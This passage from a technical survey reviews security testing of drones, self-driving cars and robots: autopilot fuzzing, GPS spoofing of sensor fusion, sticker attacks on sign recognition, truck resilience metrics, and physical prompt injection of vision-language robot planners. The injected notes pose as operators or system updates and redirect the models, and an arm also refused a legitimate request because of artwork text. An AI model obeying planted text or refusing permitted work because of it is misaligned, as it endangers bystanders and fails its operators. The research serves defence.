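The manual gave no value for k, so the team measured how long simulated drones took to stop and set k to the longest time, 12.7 seconds. A limit chosen this way cannot reveal that a drone always brakes too slowly.

PGFuzz converts each rule into a distance that is positive while the drone obeys the rule and negative once it breaks it. Suppose a parachute may be open only above 100 metres. With the parachute open at height h, the distance is (h − 100)/100. Tests at 150, 120 and 101 metres give 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01, and a test at 95 metres gives −0.05, which is a violation. A fuzzer can reach the violation much sooner by repeating inputs that lowered the distance than by guessing.

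ArduPilot's actual rule has four conditions. When the parachute opens, the motors must be armed, the drone must not be in either of two acrobatic modes, it must not be climbing, and it must be above the minimum height. PGFuzz gives a score to the parachute's state and to each way of breaking the rule:

- P1 is 1 if the parachute is open and −1 if it is closed.
- P2 is 1 if the motors are disarmed and −1 if they are armed.
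- P3 is 1 in an acrobatic mode and −1 otherwise.
- P4 is (current height − previous height) / current height, which is positive when the drone is climbing.
- P5 is (minimum height − current height) / minimum height, which is positive when the drone is too low.

The drone breaks the rule if P1 and at least one other score are positive. The distance is therefore −min(P1, max(P2, P3, P4, P5)). In the team's worked example, the minimum height is 100 metres, and P2 and P3 stay at −1.

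| Step | Height (m) | Parachute | P4 (climbing) | P5 (too low) | Distance | Next input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | Closed | 0 | 0.06 | 1 | Wind |
| 2 | 95 | Closed | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | Release parachute |
| 3 | 95 | Closed | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | More throttle |
| 4 | 99 | Closed | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 | Wind |
| 5 | 104 | Closed | 0.05 | −0.04 | 1 | Release parachute |
| 6 | 106 | Open | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.02 | None |

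ArduPilot correctly refused the first request to release the parachute because the drone was below 100 metres. It granted the second request although the drone was climbing, and the overall distance dropped to −0.02. The overall distance had not fallen before then, because it stays at 1 while the parachute is closed. PGFuzz therefore uses the separate scores to choose its inputs. It had recorded that wind and throttle raised P4, so it could use those inputs again.

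PGFuzz then removes inputs one at a time to find the shortest sequence that still breaks the rule, which helps engineers find the cause. In this case, the cause was that ArduPilot checked only the drone's height when a person released the parachute. In another test, the drone opened its parachute in the middle of a flip, lost control and hit the ground six seconds later.

In 48 hours on a desktop computer, PGFuzz found 156 previously unknown bugs. Random fuzzing found 36, or 63 when the team limited it to relevant inputs, and all of them were arithmetic errors that crashed the program. Only PGFuzz's steered search found bugs in the drones' physical behaviour.

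Developers acknowledged 106 of the 156 bugs PGFuzz found, patched nine and planned to patch another 26. The other 71 acknowledged bugs were program crashes in ArduPilot that occurred when a user set a parameter outside its documented range. ArduPilot's developers replied that users are responsible for the values they choose, and that checking every parameter could use up a flight controller's small memory. The nine patched bugs were also program crashes, so at publication developers had promised fixes for the physical misbehaviour PGFuzz was designed to find but had not yet made any.

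### Searches that start from physics, code or a language model

*ConTest* builds on RVFuzzer's approach by using Lyapunov functions, whose value, much like energy, should shrink as the aircraft settles. It offers a provable guarantee of how well the search finds bugs if errors in the model of the aircraft stay within set bounds.

In *ADGFUZZ*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sorted ten years of ArduPilot bug reports and found that 58 of 207 logic errors were mistakes in assignments, the lines of code that calculate a value and store it. In one case, the autopilot measured its progress by an imaginary point moving along the route. The code never let this point drop below a tenth of its normal speed, so in a strong wind the point could reach the next waypoint while the drone was still hundreds of metres away. Their tool, ADGFuzz, identifies from the code which inputs feed such calculations,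 partly by matching variable names, and varies those inputs together. It found 79 bugs that PGFuzz had missed.

Language models first helped to choose tests. *SAFLITE* (2024) gave a model PGFuzz's rules and used it to pick test cases that might break them. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for rules written in advance. In its tool, Impossible Mission Finder (IMF), one AI agent reads the code behind a command and suggests a possible flaw, a second writes and runs a simulator test, and a third checks the flight log for the predicted behaviour.

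The agents proposed 428 flaws. IMF set aside 235 because the simulator lacked the necessary hardware, such as a camera mount, and rejected 46 more after checking the logs. Two experts reviewed the remaining 147, rejected 40 and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 105 bugs. A stability check could miss some of these bugs. In one, PX4 accepts a new no-fly zone during a mission but does not reliably recheck the route, so the drone may fly into the zone. In another, an operator pauses the mission and the drone reports that it is holding its position but continues to the next waypoint.

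In a preliminary trial, GPT-5.4 found one PX4 flaw in all three attempts when given only the relevant code, but in none when given the full source files.

| Tool | What counts as a failure | Bugs found | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVFuzzer | Instability or departure from the mission | 89, of which 87 new | 8 confirmed, 7 of them patched |
| PGFuzz | Breaking a written rule | 156, all new | 106 acknowledged, 9 of them patched |
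| ConTest | Instability, judged by a Lyapunov function | 253, of which 58 new | 54 acknowledged |
| ADGFuzz | Effects such as crashes, wrong routes and memory errors | 87, of which 78 new | 16 confirmed for fixing |
| IMF | Behaviour that a language model predicted | 105, all new | None reported |

The totals cannot be used to rank the tools, because the teams tested different versions and counted different things as bugs. The last column is a better guide to a result's value, although a slow reply may only mean that volunteers are busy.

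### Simulation and flight

Most of these tests use software-in-the-loop simulation, in which the real autopilot code runs on an ordinary computer and a model of the physics supplies the sensor readings. A wrong model can produce false alarms or hide real bugs. Hyungsub Kim and colleagues dealt with the false alarms by reproducing all the violations on a real drone. This check could not find hidden bugs, because it covered only violations that had already appeared in simulation.

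Hardware-in-the-loop testing is more realistic than simulation alone because it runs the software on the real flight controller while a simulator simulates the flight. It can expose bugs that depend on the circuit board, but covering every combination of parts takes a lot of equipment. *Correlation-Guided Fuzz Testing for Aviation GNSS Receiver* (Haag, Prun and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a satellite-navigation receiver for aircraft but leaves jamming and spoofing for later work. RVFuzzer, PGFuzz and IMF do not cover sensor deception either, but *IMUFUZZER* searches for noise that an attacker could inject into a drone's motion sensors.

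### What an attacker gains

Anyone who can change a drone's settings can often also order it to stop its motors, so an attacker may not need these bugs. This doubt applies especially to PGFuzz's results, because 120 of the 156 bugs it found require only a changed parameter.

Both Kim teams answer that an attack using a harmful parameter value is harder to notice. Monitoring software can recognise and block an order to cut the motors in mid-air, but setting a parameter within its documented range looks like routine adjustment. The harmful value may also have no effect until the pilot attempts a demanding manoeuvre, and the crash then looks like an accident. A dishonest operator could defend the setting by saying that the manual allows it.

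This is a good argument about insiders and attackers who want to stay hidden, but it is weaker for an outsider who does not mind being noticed. Authenticating commands would stop many outsiders, but not an authorised user. The rebuilt helicopter also treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate. Wang and colleagues put more weight on quality assurance, which matters even without an attacker because users can enter a bad value by mistake.

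### The rules nobody wrote

PGFuzz can only detect violations of the rules on its list. Paparazzi had so little documentation that the team took its rules from programmers' comments and ended up with only five. The full list of 56 rules took 13.4 hours to write, which is manageable, but more time would not help with behaviour that nobody thought to specify.

IMF writes a new criterion for each suspected flaw. On a test set of 50 flight logs, its log check flagged 19 of 25 flights with a real bug and three of 25 without one. When the researchers withheld the predicted flaw, false alarms rose from three to 11. Because the check missed six real bugs in that test, some of the 46 suspicions it rejected in the main study may have been correct. In some of the 40 cases the experts rejected, the model had made the opposite error, mistaking a valid special value for an invalid one.

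*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes a fuzzer for Drone Response, a system that controls small drones through the PX4 autopilot. Drone Response's lead architect reviewed 11 suspected bugs and accepted seven as genuine mode-change failures in Drone Response and one as a bug in PX4. False alarms arose because the fuzzer's model of correct behaviour did not match the mode PX4 actually enters.

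### Searching again after a release

Autopilots need to be searched again after their code changes, because an update can introduce new faults. PX4 version 1.7.4 enforced a valid range for the delay before the drone reacts to a lost satellite signal. By version 1.9, developers had removed that check while revising the surrounding code. With an invalid delay, the drone no longer triggered its safe response in some flight modes, and in one test it drifted about 70 metres off its route. PGFuzz detected the mistake because its rule was based on the manual, which still described the correct behaviour.

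After a release, testers should first replay the saved inputs that broke earlier versions. They then need to update the rules if the documented behaviour has changed, and work out again which inputs affect which rule if developers have added or changed parameters. Finally, they need to repeat the search. They also need to run new tests when the airframe or motors change, even if the software stays the same, because a stronger drone can hold its course in winds that would blow a weaker one off course.

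PGFuzz needed only two days on one desktop computer to search three autopilots. Setting it up took 13.5 hours of manual work for ArduPilot and 6.3 for PX4, but testers can reuse much of that work. The effort of reviewing the results is harder to reduce. Taegyu Kim and colleagues attribute the developers' slow replies to the need to check each bug across many vehicle configurations and operating conditions, and a manufacturer that repeats the search for every release needs people to do these checks each time.

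## Self-driving cars and robots deceived through their sensors

The drone fuzzers searched for dangerous settings and commands but mostly did not alter the sensor readings. An attacker can also send false information to a machine whose software has no bug, so there may be nothing to patch. The receiver correctly decodes a forged satellite signal, or the camera takes a sharp picture of an altered sign, and the vehicle responds to that input as its designers intended. Testers have to find out whether the vehicle accepts the false input, whether its other sensors correct the error, and whether it ends up somewhere dangerous.

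### How a car works out its position

Civilian GPS signals carry no authentication, so a receiver can lock onto a stronger counterfeit signal. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) mentions a low-end spoofer that cost $223 and an investigation that counted 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia.

Self-driving cars need to know their position to within centimetres, and most designs combine data from three sensors. A satellite receiver gives a position on the globe. An inertial measurement unit senses acceleration and rotation. Lidar scans the surroundings with laser pulses, and software matches the scan to a stored map.

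The usual way to combine them is a Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of the position, x, and a variance, P, that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. In the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, called Apollo, the filter uses inertial data 200 times a second to predict where the car has moved. It corrects the prediction with lidar five times a second and with satellite positions once a second. For a single coordinate, a reading z with variance R changes the estimate to

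x + K(z − x), where K = P / (P + R).

If the filter's estimate is uncertain (large P) or the reading is precise (small R), K is close to 1 and the estimate moves most of the way to the reading.

Before using a reading, the filter applies a residual test. The residual is the gap between the reading and the estimate, and the test compares its square with the variance the filter expects:

χ² = (z − x)² / (P + R).

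With several coordinates, this becomes χ² = (z − Hx)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − Hx), where H converts the estimate into the quantities the sensor measures and S = HPHᵀ + R. The usual limit is 3.841, which a genuine reading of one coordinate exceeds only 5% of the time if the variances are right.

Suppose P is 0.04 m² and R is 0.05 m² for the car's sideways position, so P + R is 0.09.

- A forged position 1.5 m to the right gives χ² = 2.25 / 0.09 = 25, and the filter rejects it.
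- A forged position 0.5 m to the right gives χ² = 0.25 / 0.09 ≈ 2.8, and the filter accepts it. K is 0.44, so the estimate moves 0.22 m to the right.

The filter has no access to the true position, so one second later it compares the next satellite reading with the shifted estimate. If the variances are the same as before, a forged position 0.72 m to the right of the truth now passes, although it would have failed at the start. An error that grows in small enough steps can therefore pass every test.

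Lidar normally prevents this. Five lidar readings arrive before the next satellite position. If each is correct and has a standard deviation of 10 cm, they reduce the 22 cm error to about 2 cm. If rain or an outdated map raises the standard deviation to 1 m, about 20 cm of the error remains, and the attacker can add to it.

### FusionRipper

Shen's team first used a recorded drive in Sunnyvale, California, to search for the sequence of false positions that would do the most damage to Apollo's filter in each ten-second window. In 76% of the windows, even that sequence could not shift the filter's position estimate by 0.9 m, the smallest shift that would take a car off a local road. On a synthetic drive without sensor noise, the largest shift was under 8 cm. Combining sensors therefore offers real protection, but in 14% of the windows on the recorded drive, the shift exceeded 2 m and grew exponentially.

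The team calls this the take-over effect and traces it mainly to moments when both the filter's estimate and the lidar position are unusually uncertain. The filter then relies heavily on the satellite readings, and its estimate can drift so far that correct lidar readings fail the residual test. In the example above, with a lidar standard deviation of 10 cm, the filter would reject any lidar position more than 44 cm from its estimate, including accurate ones that could correct it.

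An attacker outside the car has to infer the filter's uncertainty from how the car moves. In FusionRipper, the team's attack, a following vehicle first applies a small, constant false offset. If the car drifts noticeably within its lane, the filter is probably vulnerable, and the attacker increases the offset exponentially. The car moves opposite to the false estimate because its controller steers to correct an error that does not exist.

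The team tested the attack from every possible starting moment in six recorded drives. When the attack could last two minutes, the best settings put the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on every drive and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. On the Apollo recording, each phase of the attack worked at most 14.1% of the time on its own, and random false positions took the car off the road in 3.7% of attempts.

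A real attacker should expect a success rate below 97%, since the team picked the best settings for each drive after trying them all. When they chose the settings on four drives and attacked a fifth, the success rates were 84.2% for leaving the road and 80.7% for entering the oncoming lane. A bigger limitation is that the team never attacked a real car, because of the cost and the laws against spoofing. The attacker also has to track the victim's position very precisely. The team expects another self-driving car could do this, but they did not try it. Letting Apollo's steering respond to the false estimate hardly changed the results, and in a simulator the complete Apollo system hit a barrier or a stop sign.

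Apollo's obstacle detection could not prevent the attack because only the positioning software determined where the car was on the road. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the position with the lane markings in camera images. This check would have to allow for worn markings and for cars that leave their lanes for good reasons. Detecting the attack also would not restore the correct position, so the car might still stop in the middle of a motorway. The results apply to Apollo as it was in 2020, and later versions would need their own tests.

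### When two sensors agree on the wrong answer

Attackers can also deceive the cameras and lidar that tell a car what is around it. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a range of such attacks. Reflected sunlight made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. Some patches on signs take effect only in a car's headlights at night. Lidar software mistook 3D-printed shapes for vehicles, and patterns resembling dirt on the road made a lane-centring system steer left. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) designed patterns whose effect depends on the camera's viewing angle. Thermal cameras, which help vehicles and drones at night and in fog, can also be deceived. According to heise online's *Study: How thermal cameras in autonomous vehicles can be tricked*, University of Florida researchers found that other heat sources can create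 phantom obstacles.

A common answer to sensor attacks is that another sensor will catch the error. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, describes a voting rule in The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*. The system follows the camera and radar if they agree, and uses lidar to break the tie if they disagree. This is a sensible defence against an attacker who can deceive only one sensor.

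Checking one sensor against another is less useful if the false reading is consistent with a true one. A camera shows the direction of a car ahead more reliably than its distance. An attacker can add a few false lidar points in the same direction, in front of the real car or behind it. The camera and lidar readings are then consistent, but the system's estimate of the car's distance can be wrong by several metres. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, explains that this "frustum attack" can make the car ahead appear to slow down or speed up. Miroslav Pajic, one of the researchers who developed the attack, saw little risk that anyone would set up lasers to trick individual cars on a motorway.

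Voting also helps little with traffic signs, because radar and lidar cannot normally read the numbers on them. For signs, Mobileye also relies on maps built from other vehicles' journeys. If a sign appears new and other drivers have not obeyed it, the system gives it less weight.

Researchers have rarely tested attacks on sensor fusion, the step that combines data from several sensors. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception published since 2019. In 41 of them, the attacker altered the sensor input, while only six attacked fusion. Sixteen studies proposed combining sensors as a defence, often without evidence that this would stop the attack in question. Most of the 48 relied on recorded data or simulation.

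### Traffic-sign attacks on cars from the showroom

To design a sticker that hides a sign from detection models, researchers usually run calculations on a model they can inspect. They then test whether the sticker transfers, meaning that it also works on models they cannot inspect. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, but tests on commercial cars remained rare.

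Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, prepared three published hiding attacks with each of two public detection models. They tried the resulting stickers on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, with one recognising both. This gave five pairs of car and sign, each with six combinations of attack and model, for 30 in all.

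In the original papers, the three attacks transferred to other models 51.6% of the time on average. On the commercial cars, two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. One of the three attacks had worked on an unnamed commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars in these tests.

The team ran the tests on a car park roof on sunny afternoons. A driver approached each sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. The team counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. The tests therefore measured whether the car recognised the sign, not whether it would have stopped.

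The low average understates the risk to owners of the vulnerable car. Two of the six stickers that the team tried on its stop-sign recognition worked in every run, and an attacker needs only one. The 28 failures are also fairly weak evidence, because each rests on only three runs. Even an attack that works 63% of the time would fail in three independent runs about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues reply that each run gives the car many chances to detect the sign and that their results never varied between runs. Thirty runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours, and the lighting would have changed during that time.

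### The sign that the car remembers

The team found one likely reason for the gap between laboratory models and commercial cars. They showed each of four cars a sign for one or three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the cars still treated the sign as present. These cars store a sign with its location and clear it only after passing that location.

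Because of this memory, a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, whereas a fake sign needs to fool the car only once. Suppose the approach gives the car m chances to store a sign, and an attack works with probability f at each chance. The probabilities of success are then

- fᵐ for hiding a real sign, and
- 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ for planting a fake one.

With five chances, a hiding attack that works 80% of the time at each chance succeeds overall only 33% of the time, because it must work at all five. A fake sign that works 20% of the time at each chance succeeds 67% of the time, because it needs to work only once. Most earlier papers averaged results over video frames, which would make the hiding attack look four times as effective as the fake sign.

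Wang and colleagues used these formulas, adjusted for distance and speed, to rescore the published attacks. Even when the attacker could inspect the target model, one hiding attack's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and another's fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. One research group had published methods for hiding stop signs and for creating fake ones. On models the attacker could not inspect, the rescored success rates of these methods were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for creating. Wang's team did not try fake signs on the four cars, so the 6.67% figure is not evidence that the cars would resist them.

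The formulas treat each chance as independent. But a sticker that fools a camera at 20 metres probably has a better than average chance of fooling it at 15, so the formula for hiding may underestimate the attacker's chance of success. Memory cannot be the whole explanation either, since the one car without it also resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition. The slow approach may have helped the cars resist. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. The test therefore gave the cars far more time to detect each sign than they would have in traffic, and hiding attacks might do better on a real road.

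### Robots that treat printed words as orders

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written request and returns text, such as a plan for the robot's arm. A vision-language-action model produces the movement commands directly. Both kinds of model can follow instructions in ordinary language, but they do not reliably distinguish the operator's instructions from other words in view. An attacker can exploit this by placing text in the robot's surroundings, which is called indirect prompt injection. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) stresses that the attacker never has to interact with the robot directly.

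*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), from UC Santa Cruz, tested misleading signs on a small robotic vehicle. The researchers parked a second vehicle in its path, so the right command was to stop, and displayed a printed sign telling it to proceed. Without the sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly gave the command to proceed 4.3% of the time. The rate rose to 87.8% with the sign on the parked vehicle and 92.5% with the sign nearby. For InternVL, an open model, it rose from 17.4% to 54.3% with the sign on the vehicle and 42.1% with it nearby. One of GPT-4o's answers included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still gave the sign as a reason to proceed.

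These percentages measure wrong commands in response to photographs from the robot's camera, not collisions. The team also ran a simulation in which the model controlled where a drone landed. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign on it.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and better controlled experiment in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They photographed the workspace of a robot arm whose task was to sort fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. On the table they placed either one of 20 misleading notes or a harmless one wishing the reader a nice day. They tested each note ten times on each of three models, with every combination of three layouts and three wordings of the command, and collected 5,670 answers without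 moving the arm.

The misleading notes worked in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never caused a wrong choice, and notes that looked like ordinary basket labels never worked either. Notes written as if they came from an operator, a safety protocol or the system itself worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command.

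Some attacks worked more often when the operator's command was more precise. Notes giving a different sorting rule never worked when the operator only asked for a fruit to go in the blue basket, but they worked in 20% of trials with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini when the operator spelled out the full sorting rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to replace.

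They also split each model's overall rate into two parts, how often its explanation mentioned the note and how often it obeyed a note it had mentioned:

- GPT-4o: 0.351 × 0.767 ≈ 0.27
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.521 × 0.564 ≈ 0.29
- Qwen3-VL-32B: 0.242 × 0.207 ≈ 0.05

GPT-4o mentioned the notes less often than Gemini but was more likely to follow the ones it mentioned. The distinction between mentioning a note and following it is useful for choosing a defence, although a model's explanation may omit things that influenced its answer.

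### Defences that also hide the warnings

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences on the same notes. The percentages show how often the attacks still worked.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| An instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| A second query that checks the plan against the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
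| Software that covers all text before the model sees the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the text seems to work for a robot that sorts fruit, because that task does not require reading. But a hospital robot may need to read a medicine label, and a warehouse robot a shelf number. Burbano and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, which have to respond to roadworkers holding up signs. These cars cannot authenticate everyone they meet on a public street.

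*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) shows both kinds of error on a physical robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. A user asked the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, and it did so despite a handwritten warning that the paint was wet. In another trial, the arm refused a legitimate request because of a phrase in a nearby artwork. A defence that judged whether the text was relevant handled both cases correctly, but two cases are too few to show how often it would work.

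These results come from models that write a plan, so the percentages may not carry over to vision-language-action models. If a model produces only movements, there is no written plan for a second query to check. Samarakoon and colleagues cite work by Jones and others in which text attacks gave complete control over robots run by vision-language-action models. They also cite earlier research on instructions hidden in audio, which covering up text would not stop.

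### Choosing what to attack and what to count

The four main studies answer different questions, so their success rates are not comparable.

| Study | What the team tested | What the attacker knew | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Positioning software on recorded drives | The victim's position, and settings learned from similar cars | An estimate far enough off to leave the road or lane |
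| Wang and colleagues | Whole commercial cars at 5 mph | Public models only | No sign shown to the driver in time |
| Burbano and colleagues | A model given photographs from a robot | The task and the model's standing instructions, but not its inner workings | The wrong command |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | A model given photographs of a workspace | The task, but not the model's inner workings | The item and basket the attacker wanted |

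Component tests are cheap enough to run thousands of times, but they can exaggerate or miss the danger to the whole machine. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), for example, describes tests that passed hostile text to the language model without using a camera. Its success rates are an upper bound because a real robot would sometimes misread the text. Whole-vehicle tests include the memory, voting and steering that can change the outcome. According to an abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session* (2025), researchers mostly run these tests in simulation because of cost and safety. A reasonable compromise is to test many inputs on components, then try the worst ones on a complete vehicle at a closed site. DARPA's SABER exercises also use whole-system attacks, but on military machines.

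Testers also have to decide how close the attacker can get and how much the attacker knows. An attacker has to put a sticker on the sign itself, while a spoofer may have to follow the car for two minutes. According to Khan and colleagues, attacks on cameras often need no inside knowledge, but most attacks on lidar and radar assume full knowledge of the system. Giving testers that knowledge is the cautious choice, as it was for the helicopter's red team, but the result then doesn't measure the risk from a passer-by.

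A test should give the attacker time to refine the attack. In Burbano and colleagues' drone-landing task, well-chosen words on a plain sign fooled GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, and adjusting the sign's appearance raised this to 72.8%. Testing only the plain sign would have badly underestimated the weakness. The final test then needs scenes that the attacker did not use to design the attack. Signs tailored to a single known image worked 84% of the time on that image but only 48% on new ones.

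A fair comparison also needs a harmless sign in the same place. Samarakoon and colleagues included one, but Burbano and colleagues removed the objects that carried their signs. The objects themselves might therefore have caused some of the change that Burbano and colleagues measured, although the models' explanations suggest that the words caused most of it.

The number of runs can also be misleading. Samarakoon and colleagues set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so ten repeats of one question are not ten independent tests. Their 1,800 attack trials per model cover 180 different combinations of note, layout and command. Testing another 20 layouts would support a claim about new situations better than another 20 repeats. Finally, testers should record the misread sign, the wrong command and any collision separately, so that engineers can tell where the error could have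 been stopped.

### Why retraining sends testers back to the start

Attacks on learned models often depend on details that differ between models. Two attacks succeeded on the vulnerable commercial car, but each worked only when the researchers had designed the sticker with a particular public model, and that model was different for each attack. In the basket experiment, a note disguised as a system update worked in 86% of trials with GPT-4o, 68% with Gemini and 2% with Qwen. Another note worked every time with Gemini under two of the commands and never with GPT-4o or Qwen.

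The four studies compared different models, and none tested the same product before and after retraining. Still, they give good reason to expect that retraining could remove one weakness and introduce another. As with the drone autopilots, testers therefore have to search again for weaknesses as well as replay the old attacks. Replaying them alone can make the new model look safer than it is, because researchers designed the old stickers to fool its predecessor.

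Other changes can have the same effect without retraining. If a carmaker shortens the time a detected sign stays in the car's memory, attacks that hide signs become easier even though the detector is identical. If a robot's owner rewrites its standing instructions, notes that never worked may start to work, as happened when the sorting rule became explicit. A robot that uses a model over the internet may also receive a new version without installing anything, so its maker needs to know which version was tested.

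Makers can harden a model by training it on hostile examples, but Gupta and Passerone warn that this generally makes the model less accurate on normal images and can slow it down. A car hardened against misleading stickers might recognise fewer pedestrians or brake a little later, so engineers also have to repeat the ordinary driving tests.

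## A truck infected on purpose to measure its recovery

DARPA's red team started inside the rebuilt helicopter's camera partition and could not reach the flight controls. This yes-or-no result does not measure how much an attack reduces a machine's performance or how long the machine takes to recover. In *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* (2023), Weisman, Kott and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, set out to measure both on a truck. They assumed the truck had to recover by itself because it could get no help by radio, as might happen in remote mountains or if malware blocked its communications.

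### Real control units in a simulated truck

The truck was mostly software. Its real parts came from a Toyota test kit called PASTA and were electronic control units, the small computers that run a vehicle's engine and other functions. Unity, a program for making video games, simulated the rest of the truck, its driver and a 151 km course with flat roads, hills and long slopes. When the simulated driver pressed the accelerator, Unity sent a message to the real control units and used their reply to set the simulated throttle.

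The malware was simulated too. Ellis, Parker and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience*, explain that a command made a component behave as if it were infected. The experiment therefore assumes that the attacker is already inside, and it is no evidence of how hard it would be to break in. The team simulated three attacks:

- A cooling fan that never switches off. In Ellis and colleagues' light vehicle, the fan uses about 50 horsepower and cuts the torque available to the wheels by about a quarter.
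- A suspension controller that reports a dangerous tilt, which puts the truck into a "limp home" mode with fewer gears.
- An engine controller that makes the engine run erratically.

To stop the fan attack, defensive software watches the coolant temperature, waits to confirm that an anomaly persists, and then reinstalls the fan controller's software, which takes the controller offline for 20 seconds. A truck cannot drive without an engine controller, so a backup takes over while the engine controller is repaired. The backup has different hardware and software so that the same malware should not affect both, but the engine runs less well on it.

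The team calls everything that helps the truck resist and recover "bonware". This includes defensive software and physical features, such as a mechanical thermostat that malware cannot reprogram.

The main series combined three trucks, five terrains, four cargo weights and four scenarios (the three attacks and a baseline with no attack). With 30 runs of each combination, the series had 7,200 runs of about 15 minutes each. The simulated driver's speed varied randomly, but each attack run had a baseline run with the same variations.

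### How functionality falls and recovers

Functionality, F(t), is how well the truck does its job at time t. Adding it up from the start of the run gives the accomplishment, A(t) = ∫ F(τ) dτ. If functionality is speed, for example, accomplishment is the distance covered.

The model gives malware an effectiveness M and bonware an effectiveness B, both per second. Malware removes functionality at the rate M·F, so it does less damage per second as less remains to lose. Bonware restores it at the rate B·(Fₙ − F), where Fₙ is normal functionality. Together:

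dF/dt = B(Fₙ − F) − M·F.

Functionality stops changing when the two effects cancel, which happens at the level

F* = Fₙ · B / (M + B).

If M and B are constant, the full solution is

F(t) = F* + (F(0) − F*) · e^(−(M + B)t).

F* is below Fₙ whenever M is above zero. Bonware can therefore limit the damage while the malware is active, but full recovery requires removing the malware.

The following example uses invented numbers, with normal functionality set to 1.

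| Time | Situation | M | B | Functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 s | Malware active, no response yet | 0.03 | 0 | Falls from 1 to 0.55 |
| 20–80 s | Bonware working against active malware | 0.03 | 0.07 | Rises to 0.70 and levels off |
| 80–300 s | Malware gone | 0 | 0.07 | Reaches 0.85 after 10 s and 0.98 after 40 s |

The low point is e^(−0.03 × 20) ≈ 0.55. The balance is 0.07 / (0.03 + 0.07) = 0.70. Ten seconds after the malware has gone, functionality is 1 − 0.30 · e^(−0.07 × 10) ≈ 0.85.

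### Estimating the two rates from a run

An engineer could calculate M and B from a clean curve. In the middle phase of the example, the curve levels off at 0.70, so B/(M + B) = 0.70. The gap to that level shrinks by 63% every ten seconds, so M + B = 0.10. Together these give B = 0.07 and M = 0.03.

Real curves are noisier, so the team processed them in three steps.

1. They replaced each reading with the median of the readings in a 72-second window. The cooling fan normally switches on and off in a 72-second cycle, which would otherwise show up in the fuel data.
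2. They averaged the 30 runs of each condition and divided performance under attack by baseline performance. A value of 1 then means normal functionality.
3. They used Bayesian statistical software to find the values of M and B, and the times when the decline and the recovery began, that best explain the curve. The software also gives a range of plausible values for each.

In one fitted example, M was 0.0019 and B was 0.0222. The formula gives a balance of 92%, about where the measured curve levelled off. The estimates seem repeatable. Ellis and colleagues started the fan attack at 283 seconds in one run and 619 in another, and estimated M at 0.008 both times and B at 0.048 and 0.046.

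It is less clear what B measures. For the engine attack on the heavy truck, B was at least ten times M, and Weisman and colleagues attribute this largely to the truck's machinery. Kott and Linkov (2021) argued in *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It* that the only way to know whether a defence helps is to measure resilience with and without it. The main series had no runs with the defensive software switched off, so it cannot show how much of the recovery was due to that software.

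### One score for the whole run

The resilience score, R, is the area under the functionality curve during an attack divided by the area under the baseline curve:

R = ∫ F_attack dt / ∫ F_baseline dt.

In the invented example, the areas lost in the three phases are 5.0, 19.5 and 4.3, which total 28.8. The baseline area is 300, so R = (300 − 28.8) / 300 ≈ 0.90, meaning the truck did about 90% of its normal work.

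Dividing by the baseline allows a fair comparison between different trucks. If a light truck travels twice as far per litre as a heavy one, the same proportional damage reduces its fuel efficiency by twice as many kilometres per litre, but R is the same for both.

In the experiment, the suspension attack hardly affected the medium truck's fuel efficiency on flat roads but reduced it on hills, where heavier cargo made the loss worse. The fan attack, by contrast, reduced efficiency more when the load was light, because a lightly loaded truck needs little engine power and the power the fan wastes is a larger share of the total.

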